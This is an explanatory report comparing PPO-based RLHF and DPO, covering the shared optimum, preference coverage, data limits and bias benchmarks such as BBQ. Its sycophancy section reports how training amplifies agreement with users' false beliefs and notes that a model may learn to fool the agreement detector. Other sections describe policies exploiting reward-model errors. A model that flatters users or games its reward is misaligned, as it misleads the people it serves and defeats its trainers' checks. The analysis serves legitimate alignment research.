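# Does direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduce the biases that PPO-based RLHF introduces into language models?

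## How PPO and DPO turn human choices into model behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. In its classic form, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the second model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model on the same comparisons with one loss function, without a separate scoring model or reinforcement learning.

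"Bias" here means any systematic shift in a model's behaviour that its trainers did not intend. Both PPO and DPO can make a model more likely to agree with a user who is wrong, pad its answers, repeat stereotypes or write as though it had feelings. DPO has fewer components than PPO, which gives some reason to hope that it adds less bias, but the strength of that reason depends on which components DPO leaves out.

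### From base model to preference pairs

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 this way on more than 15 trillion tokens. A base model continues a text, whether or not the continuation answers anything. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition September 2026) shows this with an unfinished sentence about the US president in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

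The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example answers and train the model to reproduce them, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training procedure later models followed. Hired labelers wrote the example answers, and the dataset had about 13,000 prompts.

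Next, the SFT model writes several answers to each prompt, and people compare them. Each preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The comparison set covered about 33,000 prompts.

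The running example is a pair of answers from Zeng and colleagues. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer recommends a polite explanation and drafts one, with an apology and a new deadline. The rejected answer tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

### The reward model and PPO

A choice between two answers is not yet a number that an algorithm can raise. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952, supplies the link. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

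$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each answer's score plus some random error and picks whichever looks higher. The model uses one score for everybody, so if two groups of people reliably want different things, it treats their disagreement as random error.

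The reward model estimates these scores. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and training minimises

$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score climbs above the rejected one's. Developers need such a stand-in because people cannot judge answers fast enough to give feedback at every training step, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) points out.

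With the reward model fixed, PPO looks for a language model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training (the "policy"), with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have drifted from the reference model's. $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this drift, so a small $\beta$ allows large departures. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kinds the reward model scores accurately, and stops the output from collapsing into a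 few high-scoring replies.

In each round of PPO, the current model writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the trainer subtracts the drift penalty. Another network, called the value function or critic, predicts the reward from each token onwards. The update makes tokens more probable where the actual reward exceeds the prediction and less probable where it falls short. PPO also limits how far each update goes. Once a token's probability has moved far enough from its value when the answer was written, that token stops contributing to further movement in the same direction. The updated model then writes new answers for the next round.

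### The DPO loss

DPO rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward $r$, there is a language model that best satisfies the penalised objective above. Rafailov and colleagues write the reward in terms of that model, as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains can go straight into the reward model's loss in place of the scores:

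$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols are the same as before. An answer's "score" is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability at the start of training. Rafailov and colleagues call this an implicit reward. The language model serves as its own reward model, and in theory PPO and DPO have the same optimum.

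Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by how badly the implicit rewards currently order the pair, so pairs that the model already separates well have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

### One preference pair through both methods

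The student's email shows how this works, using invented numbers. PPO-based training first uses the pair of answers to train the reward model. Before training, the reward model scores the polite answer 0.3 and the curt one 0.5, so it wrongly favours the curt one. Training moves the scores to 1.4 and −0.6. The polite answer now leads by 2, which gives a predicted 88% chance that a person prefers it. The pair is not used directly after that, and PPO never trains the language model on either text.

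PPO trains on new answers that the model writes. Say the model writes a short apology with a new date, and the reward model scores it 1.6. If the logarithm of this answer's probability has risen by 3 since the SFT stage and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, which leaves a reward of 1.3. If the critic predicted 0.9, PPO makes the answer more likely because its reward was higher than predicted. Now suppose the model writes a long, grovelling apology and the reward model scores it 2.5. The polite answer in the original pair was longer than the curt one and also contained an apology. A single pair doesn't show which of these features led the person to choose the polite answer. If the reward model learned to favour apologies, it will give higher scores to answers with more of them, and PPO will reinforce those answers when the model happens to produce them.

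DPO trains the language model directly on the pair. At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. Suppose that after some steps the log-probability of the polite answer has risen by 4 and that of the curt answer has fallen by 6. The difference between the log-ratios is then 10. Multiplying it by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 1, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 73% for the polite answer.

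The loss would be the same if the polite answer's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the curt answer's by 12, because the difference would still be 10. But the polite answer would then be about seven times less likely than before training. Lambert calls this pattern preference displacement and says that, in practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one more. The lost probability moves to other answers, which may include ones that appear in no preference pair.

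### Memory, data and answers outside the pairs

PPO and DPO differ most visibly in how many models they need during training. PPO needs at least four, which *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists as the model in training, the frozen reference model, the reward model and the critic. DPO needs only the first two. A developer using DPO can also run the reference model over the dataset once, store its log-probabilities and remove it from memory, which Lambert says halves peak memory use.

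The methods also differ in where their training text comes from. PPO is online, meaning that it learns from answers the current model has just written. It can also use prompts that have no human comparisons, and InstructGPT's PPO stage used about 31,000 of them. Standard DPO is offline and learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, often written by another model. However, Tülu 3's DPO data included some answers from the model being trained, and a variant called online DPO samples new answers throughout training. Developers can therefore move DPO towards online training without going back to PPO. An experiment that compares standard DPO with PPO changes both the training algorithm and the source of the answers.

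For bias, the most important difference between PPO and DPO is probably how they treat answers outside the preference pairs. PPO samples such answers and the reward model scores them, so training can correct a bias as it emerges, but can equally reinforce it if the scores are wrong. DPO neither samples nor scores answers outside its pairs. Their probabilities can still change, because all answers share the same weights, but nothing in the training checks those changes. Lambert says the practical effect of this is not well known, but suggests it as one possible reason why online methods can do better than plain DPO.

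### Variants, and what developers use now

Experiments on preference training often include close relatives of the two methods. Four of them modify or replace the DPO loss, and RLOO and GRPO simplify PPO:

- IPO (identity preference optimisation) trains on pairs directly, without presupposing a reward model behind people's choices, as *InstructionCP* (2024) summarises it.
- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) needs no pairs, only single answers with a label of desirable or undesirable.
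- SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model, averages log-probability over the length of the answer, and sets a target margin between chosen and rejected.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines an SFT-like pull towards the chosen answer with a small penalty term, also without a reference model.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models, samples several answers per prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others, so it needs no critic.
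- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps PPO's limited steps but replaces the critic with the average and spread of rewards in a group of answers.

Few developers now simply choose between PPO and DPO. In the published recipes Lambert surveys, DPO-style training is one stage among several. Tülu 3, from late 2024, went through SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both open models from 2025, also had a preference stage, but its pairs were built without human judges. The chosen answers came from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a tiny one. DeepSeek R1 was trained with GRPO, first on reasoning problems and later with reward models for general preferences.

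Several 2026 models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, add a stage in which specialised teacher models, trained with reinforcement learning, train a single student on the student's own output. Lambert still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO-style methods on synthetic pairs, and he expects investment in reinforcement learning for preferences to grow again. The leading closed developers do not publish their full training recipes, so outsiders cannot tell how much they use either method.

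### Four places where a bias can enter

The SFT examples can shift a model's stances before PPO or DPO begins. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked the stances that models took on contested topics during training. On immigration, SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised a small Llama 3 model's probability of a neutral stance by 0.38. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised it by 0.01. Neither dataset was compiled to teach views on immigration. Because the SFT model normally becomes the reference model, PPO and DPO both penalise the language model for moving away from what it learned during SFT.

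Annotators' choices are another source of bias. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. Those preferences also reflect the instructions labelers received. When criteria conflicted, the InstructGPT team prioritised helpfulness to the user in the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. That decision is defensible, but it might favour answers that please. Where a language model does the annotating, as in most popular DPO datasets, the data also reflects that model's biases. Lambert notes that GPT-4 is known to favour long answers and text that resembles its own.

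Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) note in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that reward modelling introduces approximation errors of its own. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. Labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so accuracy on ordinary pairs was already about as high as the labels allowed. Such a figure is therefore little evidence about systematic mistakes, and even less about how well a reward model judges the unfamiliar answers that PPO reaches later.

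Finally, the optimiser can produce a shift that comes from neither the data nor the reward model. PPO reinforces only the responses it samples, and its result depends on $\beta$, the step limit and the quality of the critic. DPO can move probability onto answers that no annotator compared. Bhatia and colleagues found that PPO, DPO and SimPO left models with different expressed values when trained on the same preference data, so the choice of algorithm has some effect of its own.

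Switching from PPO to DPO changes neither the SFT examples nor the annotators' choices. It removes the separate reward model, the online sampling, and the critic and step limit that PPO uses to learn from the sampled answers. DPO still has an implicit reward, expressed in the log-ratios, which can pick up the wrong pattern from a pair just as a separate reward model can. A DPO-trained model may also learn to favour apologies, for example. DPO therefore reduces bias only if the separate reward model and PPO's way of sampling and learning against it add more bias than DPO's own weaknesses do. To measure this, an experiment has to use the same SFT model and the same pairs for both methods. Comparing one company's PPO-trained assistant with another's DPO-trained one mixes these effects with those of different SFT examples and annotators' choices.

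## What theory predicts about bias under each method

PPO and DPO start from the same objective. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, they produce the same language model, so a bias in the annotators' choices passes into both. Theory predicts different results when those conditions fail, for example because the preference pairs leave out answers that the model can write, or because a model is too small to represent what it should learn.

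### The optimum that PPO and DPO share

For each prompt $x$, the penalised objective that PPO maximises has a closed-form solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve for the reward. The result is the log-ratio expression on which DPO rests, with $\beta\log Z(x)$ as the term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting it into the objective for any language model $\pi$ gives

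$$\beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi$. The divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so only $\pi^*$ maximises the objective. $\pi^*$ therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and a smaller $\beta$ makes that growth steeper.

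DPO's loss is lowest at the same model, $\pi^*$. Suppose annotators prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$, and the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards gives a predicted probability of $q$. The average loss on the pair is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q=p$. If that holds for every pair, the implicit rewards differ by exactly as much as the rewards behind the annotators' choices. The only language model with those differences is $\pi^*$.

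According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025), this equality requires unlimited comparisons, no optimisation errors, a reward model that can represent the true reward, and a language model that can represent $\pi^*$. "True reward" here means whatever score explains the annotators' choices under the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators like flattery, flattery raises the true reward, and a perfect run of either method will reproduce it.

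Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) dispute the shared optimum in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, claiming that DPO's target differs from the distribution in the original DPO paper. Under the conditions that Shi and colleagues state, however, the shared optimum follows directly from the algebra above.

### How a 60% preference becomes 98%

Suppose a model can give two answers to the student who asked how to reply to a professor. One is a plain draft, and the other has the same content in a human-like tone, with a remark about how stressful deadlines are. The model starts out equally likely to give either. Annotators prefer the human-like answer 60% of the time.

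Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$. The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the starting odds of the human-like answer by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, which equals $1.5^{1/\beta}$. The table shows the result for models that start with a 50% or 10% probability of giving the human-like answer.

| β | Human-like answer, starting at 50% | Human-like answer, starting at 10% |
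|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |

If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model reproduces the annotators' split at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$, it gives the human-like answer almost every time, although annotators chose the other answer four times in ten. PPO and DPO have the same optimum in every row, so changing the method while keeping $\beta$ fixed would not reduce the bias. Increasing $\beta$ would reduce it, but the model would also learn less from the annotators' other preferences. If an experiment runs PPO and DPO with different penalties, or stops one of them earlier, a difference in optimisation strength can therefore look like a difference between the methods.

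### When training amplifies sycophancy

Real prompts have a great many possible answers, some agreeing with the user and some not. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend the calculation to this case. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and set $A(x,y)=1$ if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. In their notation a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. With $\beta$ as the penalty strength, as above, their result for the optimum is

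$$P_{\pi^*}(A=1)-P_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(A=1) \;=\; \frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

The starting model agrees with probability $p_1$ and does not agree with probability $p_0$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the rest. Sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. In the two-answer example, which is a special case, $\beta=0.1$ makes $m_1$ about 58 and $m_0$ equal to 1, and the formula gives the same jump from 50% to 98%. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, $p_1p_0$ is close to zero, so training increases sycophancy only slightly unless the reward gap is very large.

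When the penalty is strong enough that training changes little, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this reward gap to the annotators. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one, then average over the pairs. If Bradley-Terry describes the annotators' choices correctly, this average equals the reward gap. If it describes them only approximately, the average must exceed a margin that grows with the error for the theory to predict a rise in sycophancy.

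The average log-odds can be negative for agreeing answers even when they win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mildly flattering, and annotators prefer each of these to a correction 60% of the time. The tenth is grossly false and loses 99% of its comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections because the grossly false answers lose by such a wide margin. With a very strong penalty, training would make the model marginally less sycophantic. With $\beta=0.1$ and a model that initially agrees half the time, agreement would rise to 98%, as training drops the gross falsehoods and moves probability onto the mild flattery. A reward model that gives agreeing answers a lower average reward than corrections can therefore still produce a sycophantic assistant.

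Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The corrected model is the closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum among all models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does. In the tone example, the same formula gives $\lambda=\ln 1.5$, which cancels the reward gap and returns the human-like answer to 50%. The correction does not remove sycophancy that the model learned during SFT. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which the model may learn to fool during training. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their minimal penalty.

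The penalty is described as an addition to PPO's reward, but it can also be written into DPO's loss. The loss would add $\lambda(A_w-A_l)$ to the difference in implicit rewards, where $A_w$ and $A_l$ indicate whether the chosen and rejected answers agree with the user. This term would account for part of the annotators' preference for agreement, so the language model would not need to learn that part.

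The paper's experiments test the condition on the reward. The prompts were factual questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and similar sets, with added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or the challenge "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, with a similar share for all three reward models.

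Shapira and colleagues then used best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers from an SFT model and keeps the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the predicted mechanism, although the two instructions may also have changed the tone of the answers, so some of the measured gap could reflect style. A PPO-trained model was more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from, but this was only one checkpoint, and its training involved more than the reward models in the test.

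The theoretical result describes $\pi^*$ and does not depend on PPO. Shapira and colleagues treat $\pi^*$ as the model that PPO approximates near convergence. Their best-of-N result does not involve training the language model. Under ideal conditions, $\pi^*$ is also DPO's optimum, so the same condition on the reward predicts whether DPO will amplify sycophancy. However, Shapira and colleagues did not test a DPO-trained model, and the implicit reward that DPO learns from limited data may favour agreement on different prompts than a separate reward model does.

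### Answers missing from the preference pairs

The two methods share an optimum only if the comparisons cover every answer. For example, the student's question could have a third answer that no annotator saw, in which the model falsely claims to have once been a student who missed deadlines. The starting model gives this answer a probability of 10%, and the plain and human-like answers 45% each.

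With $\beta=0.5$, DPO's loss is lowest when the human-like answer is 2.25 times as likely as the plain one. The loss doesn't include the third answer, so probabilities of 62%, 28% and 10% minimise it, and so do 14%, 6% and 80%. Where training ends up depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and how changing the first two probabilities affects the third.

PPO can sample the life story, which the reward model then scores. With the plain answer's score set to 0, the human-like answer scores 0.41. At the optimum, the life story's share falls to 1% if it scores −1 and rises to 34% if it scores 1. With $\beta=0.1$, a score of 1 would raise its share to 99%.

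A theorem in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) states that PPO's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's. PPO's solutions here are the language models it would produce if it optimised perfectly, using reward models that fit the preference pairs as well as possible. All of these language models minimise the DPO loss, but so do some others that PPO would not produce under these conditions.

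The first half of the proof uses the closed form to show that the log-ratios of a PPO solution reproduce its reward model, up to a constant for each prompt. The solution's DPO loss therefore equals the reward model's loss, which is already minimal. So if PPO exploits an error in a reward model that fits the pairs perfectly, the resulting language model is also a valid solution for DPO.

Xu and colleagues use an example with three answers to show that DPO can reach solutions PPO cannot. The reference model gives the first two answers 50% each and the third zero, and the data contains one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO's loss is minimal whenever the second answer has zero probability, so a model that gives the three answers 10%, 0% and 90% is a solution. PPO cannot reach it because $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's reference probability by some factor, so the third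 answer's probability stays at zero.

This half of the theorem depends on that zero probability, which limits how far it applies to language models, because they normally give every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability. If both the reference model and a DPO solution do so, the solution's implicit reward is itself a reward model that fits the pairs equally well, and the solution is the PPO optimum for that reward. The sets of PPO and DPO solutions then contain the same models, apart from limiting cases in which a probability falls to zero. In practice, the two methods differ in which of the many solutions training finds.

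Xu and colleagues studied this in a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the comparisons covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also overvalued some unseen responses, but PPO still gave them low probability and learned the best policy. They attribute this to the divergence penalty, which PPO applies to the responses it samples. DPO's loss contains the same $\beta$ but evaluates the log-ratios only on responses in the dataset.

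Evidence from larger models is less favourable to PPO. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested a reward model on answers written during reinforcement learning, using a stronger "gold" model in place of human judgement. The reward model picked the better answer in 75.91% of comparisons when the answers contained only tokens that were plausible given its training data, but in 58.10%, not far above chance, when they contained other tokens. Answers with these other tokens also became more common as training went on. PPO's advantage on unseen answers thus shrinks as the model moves away from its starting point, which is also when it can exploit the reward model's errors most.

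### Limited numbers of comparisons

Even with good coverage, a finite dataset gives only an estimate of the annotators' preferences. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, calculate how far each method falls short of the best achievable reward. Their setting has finite sets of prompts and answers, and choices that follow Bradley-Terry. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features of the answer, and the logarithm of the language model's probability is a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, up to a constant. They also assume that training finds the exact optimum. With $n$ comparisons, the errors from limited data are of order

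$$\text{PPO-based RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

The penalty adds an error to both methods because it keeps them from fully maximising the reward. The bounds also include factors for how well the comparisons cover the features, and the bound for PPO omits logarithmic terms.

DPO's error starts higher than PPO's but shrinks faster as data accumulates. If both models have $d$ features, and ignoring constants, the errors are equal at $n=d/\beta^2$ comparisons. With $\beta=0.1$, that is 100 comparisons per feature. Nika and colleagues say that language models usually have fewer comparisons than features, which would favour PPO-based RLHF. This threshold cannot be applied to a real model, whose features are not fixed in advance. DPO's bound also holds only above a minimum $n$. Nika and colleagues also find that DPO does best if $\beta$ shrinks in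 proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. Its error then falls at the same rate as PPO's, and which error is smaller depends on how many features each model has.

The comparison changes if the reward model cannot express what annotators care about. Suppose they value a sincere apology, but the reward model's features record only how many apologies an answer contains. PPO-based RLHF then has an extra error of up to twice the mismatch between the true reward and the reward model's best approximation to it, and no amount of data removes this error. DPO's extra error has the same upper bound, but it can shrink towards zero if the developer lowers $\beta$ as the dataset grows. This works only if the language model can still represent the optimum closely.

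Shi and colleagues find a further advantage for separate reward models when annotators' choices depend on only a few features. In a task with two-token answers, $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward of the first token. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model can learn them with an error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. If 50 features out of 1,000 matter, $k\log d$ is about 345, so DPO needs roughly three times as many comparisons, constants aside. DPO needs more because it must learn, for each token, how good the answer is likely to become if the reference model writes the rest. This depends on the reference model's possible continuations as well as the reward, so it can be complicated even when the preference is simple.

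The reward model reaches this lower error only with an estimator that limits how many features it uses. The ordinary reward-model loss has no such limit, and the proof does not extend directly to answers of three or more tokens. However, Shi and colleagues found the same tendency in a small experiment that trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. The separate reward model judged answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, and its lead was larger with less data.

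### Models too limited to learn the optimum

With unlimited data, the remaining question is what each model can represent. Shi and colleagues compare the methods by the reward that the final language model earns, minus the divergence penalty:

| What the models can represent | Higher expected result |
|---|---|
| Both can represent their targets | Equal |
| The language model cannot, the reward model can | PPO-based RLHF |
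| The reward model cannot, the language model can | DPO |
| Neither can, and their limits are the same | Equal for standard DPO; online DPO can do better than both |
| Neither can, and one is more limited | Either, depending on the task |

In the second and third rows, the named method is never worse and in some tasks strictly better. When only the language model is limited, PPO has an accurate reward and searches for the best model it can reach. DPO finds the model that best predicts which response was preferred in each pair, and that model may get a lower reward. Online DPO does not generally close this gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to make it follow the reward more closely.

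Shi and colleagues tested these cases on GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the language model by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. PPO-based RLHF did better with the weak language model, and online DPO did better with the weak reward model. Online DPO also did better when both were weakened, which they attribute to the reward model being the more limited of the two. They give a similar explanation for why DPO outperformed PPO in the original DPO results, where the reward model was small and had trained for only three epochs.

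These results all measure reward, and what they imply about bias depends on where the bias comes from. If annotators prefer flattery, a method that learns their preferences more accurately will also learn that preference more accurately. Plentiful data and a better reward model can then make the bias worse, while a reward model too crude to recognise subtle flattery might filter some of it out. If the annotators' choices are sound and training adds the bias, greater accuracy helps reduce it.

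Theory predicts less added bias from DPO than from PPO-based RLHF when the reward model is weak compared with the language model and the preference pairs cover the kinds of answers the model will later write. It predicts less added bias from PPO-based RLHF when comparisons are few, or when the trained model moves far from the answers in the pairs, as long as the reward model stays accurate on the new answers. Developers can check that accuracy by asking people to compare answers from late in training. For bias that annotators share, theory predicts no difference between the methods at equal $\beta$. A larger $\beta$, different annotators or an explicit penalty should affect this bias more than the choice between PPO and DPO.

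## Tests before and after training: does RLHF add bias, and does DPO add less?

Tests from 2023 gave conflicting results on whether RLHF adds bias, and none of them included DPO. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, then applied both PPO and DPO to the same base models. In the April 2024 version of the paper, DPO did better than PPO on four of five tests. In the revised 2025 version, agreement with stereotypes rose steeply under both methods, and most of the rise came from supervised fine-tuning.

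### Early tests of RLHF

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) found that stereotyping fell with more RLHF. They tested Anthropic dialogue models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters at intervals between 50 and 1,000 training steps. Their main test was BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), a set of 58,492 questions on nine social categories such as age, religion and disability. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text gives no evidence either way, so the correct option is that it can't be determined. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype.

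After 800 training steps, the score was near 0 for the smaller models and about 0.20 for those with more than 22 billion parameters. The 175-billion-parameter model's score fell as training continued, and it fell most when the prompt also asked for an unbiased answer.

The other two tests complicate this result. In one, Winogender, a model fills in the pronoun for a worker such as a nurse. The score is the correlation, across occupations, between how often the model uses female pronouns and the share of workers who are women. More RLHF had no clear effect on this correlation.

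The last test asked whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and Ganguli and colleagues changed only the student's race. When the prompt also told the model to ignore race, the largest model was 15 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white student after 50 training steps. The gap was zero at about 600 steps, and at 1,000 steps the model favoured Black students by 10 points. The size and direction of the bias therefore depended on how long the model was trained.

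Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found the opposite trend for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement known from human psychology. One is the certainty effect. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, even though the $4,000 gamble has the higher expected value both times. Another is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. A third is the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse product to a list draws buyers towards the product it most resembles.

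Itzhak and colleagues wrote questions with and without the feature that triggers each bias. The bias score is the difference in how often the model gives the target answer with and without the trigger, so 0 means the trigger has no effect. The table shows some of the results. For belief bias, "valid" and "invalid" refer to the arguments in the questions.

| Bias | GPT-3 (base) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Mistral 7B (base) | Mistral 7B Instruct |
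|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Decoy effect, cheaper product | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Itzhak and colleagues treat text-davinci-002 as GPT-3 after instruction tuning (a form of SFT) and text-davinci-003 as a model that also went through RLHF. On that reading, RLHF raised the certainty effect from 0.24 to 0.67. But OpenAI did not publish exactly how the two models differ, so the gap could also come from other changes. The Mistral result is easier to interpret because Mistral 7B Instruct had instruction tuning and no RLHF. Its scores for certainty and belief bias were still well above those of its base model.

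A low score for a base model can also mean that its answers hardly depended on the question. In the decoy test, GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, regardless of the options, and a model that answers this way cannot show a human-like reaction to them. Itzhak and colleagues also scored the models differently, comparing the probabilities of a fixed list of answers for base models but using the generated text for tuned models. When they added a few unrelated examples to show the base models the format, most scores stayed low, but Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as in the instruction-tuned version. For that bias at least, the base model already had the tendency, and a few examples were enough to reveal it.

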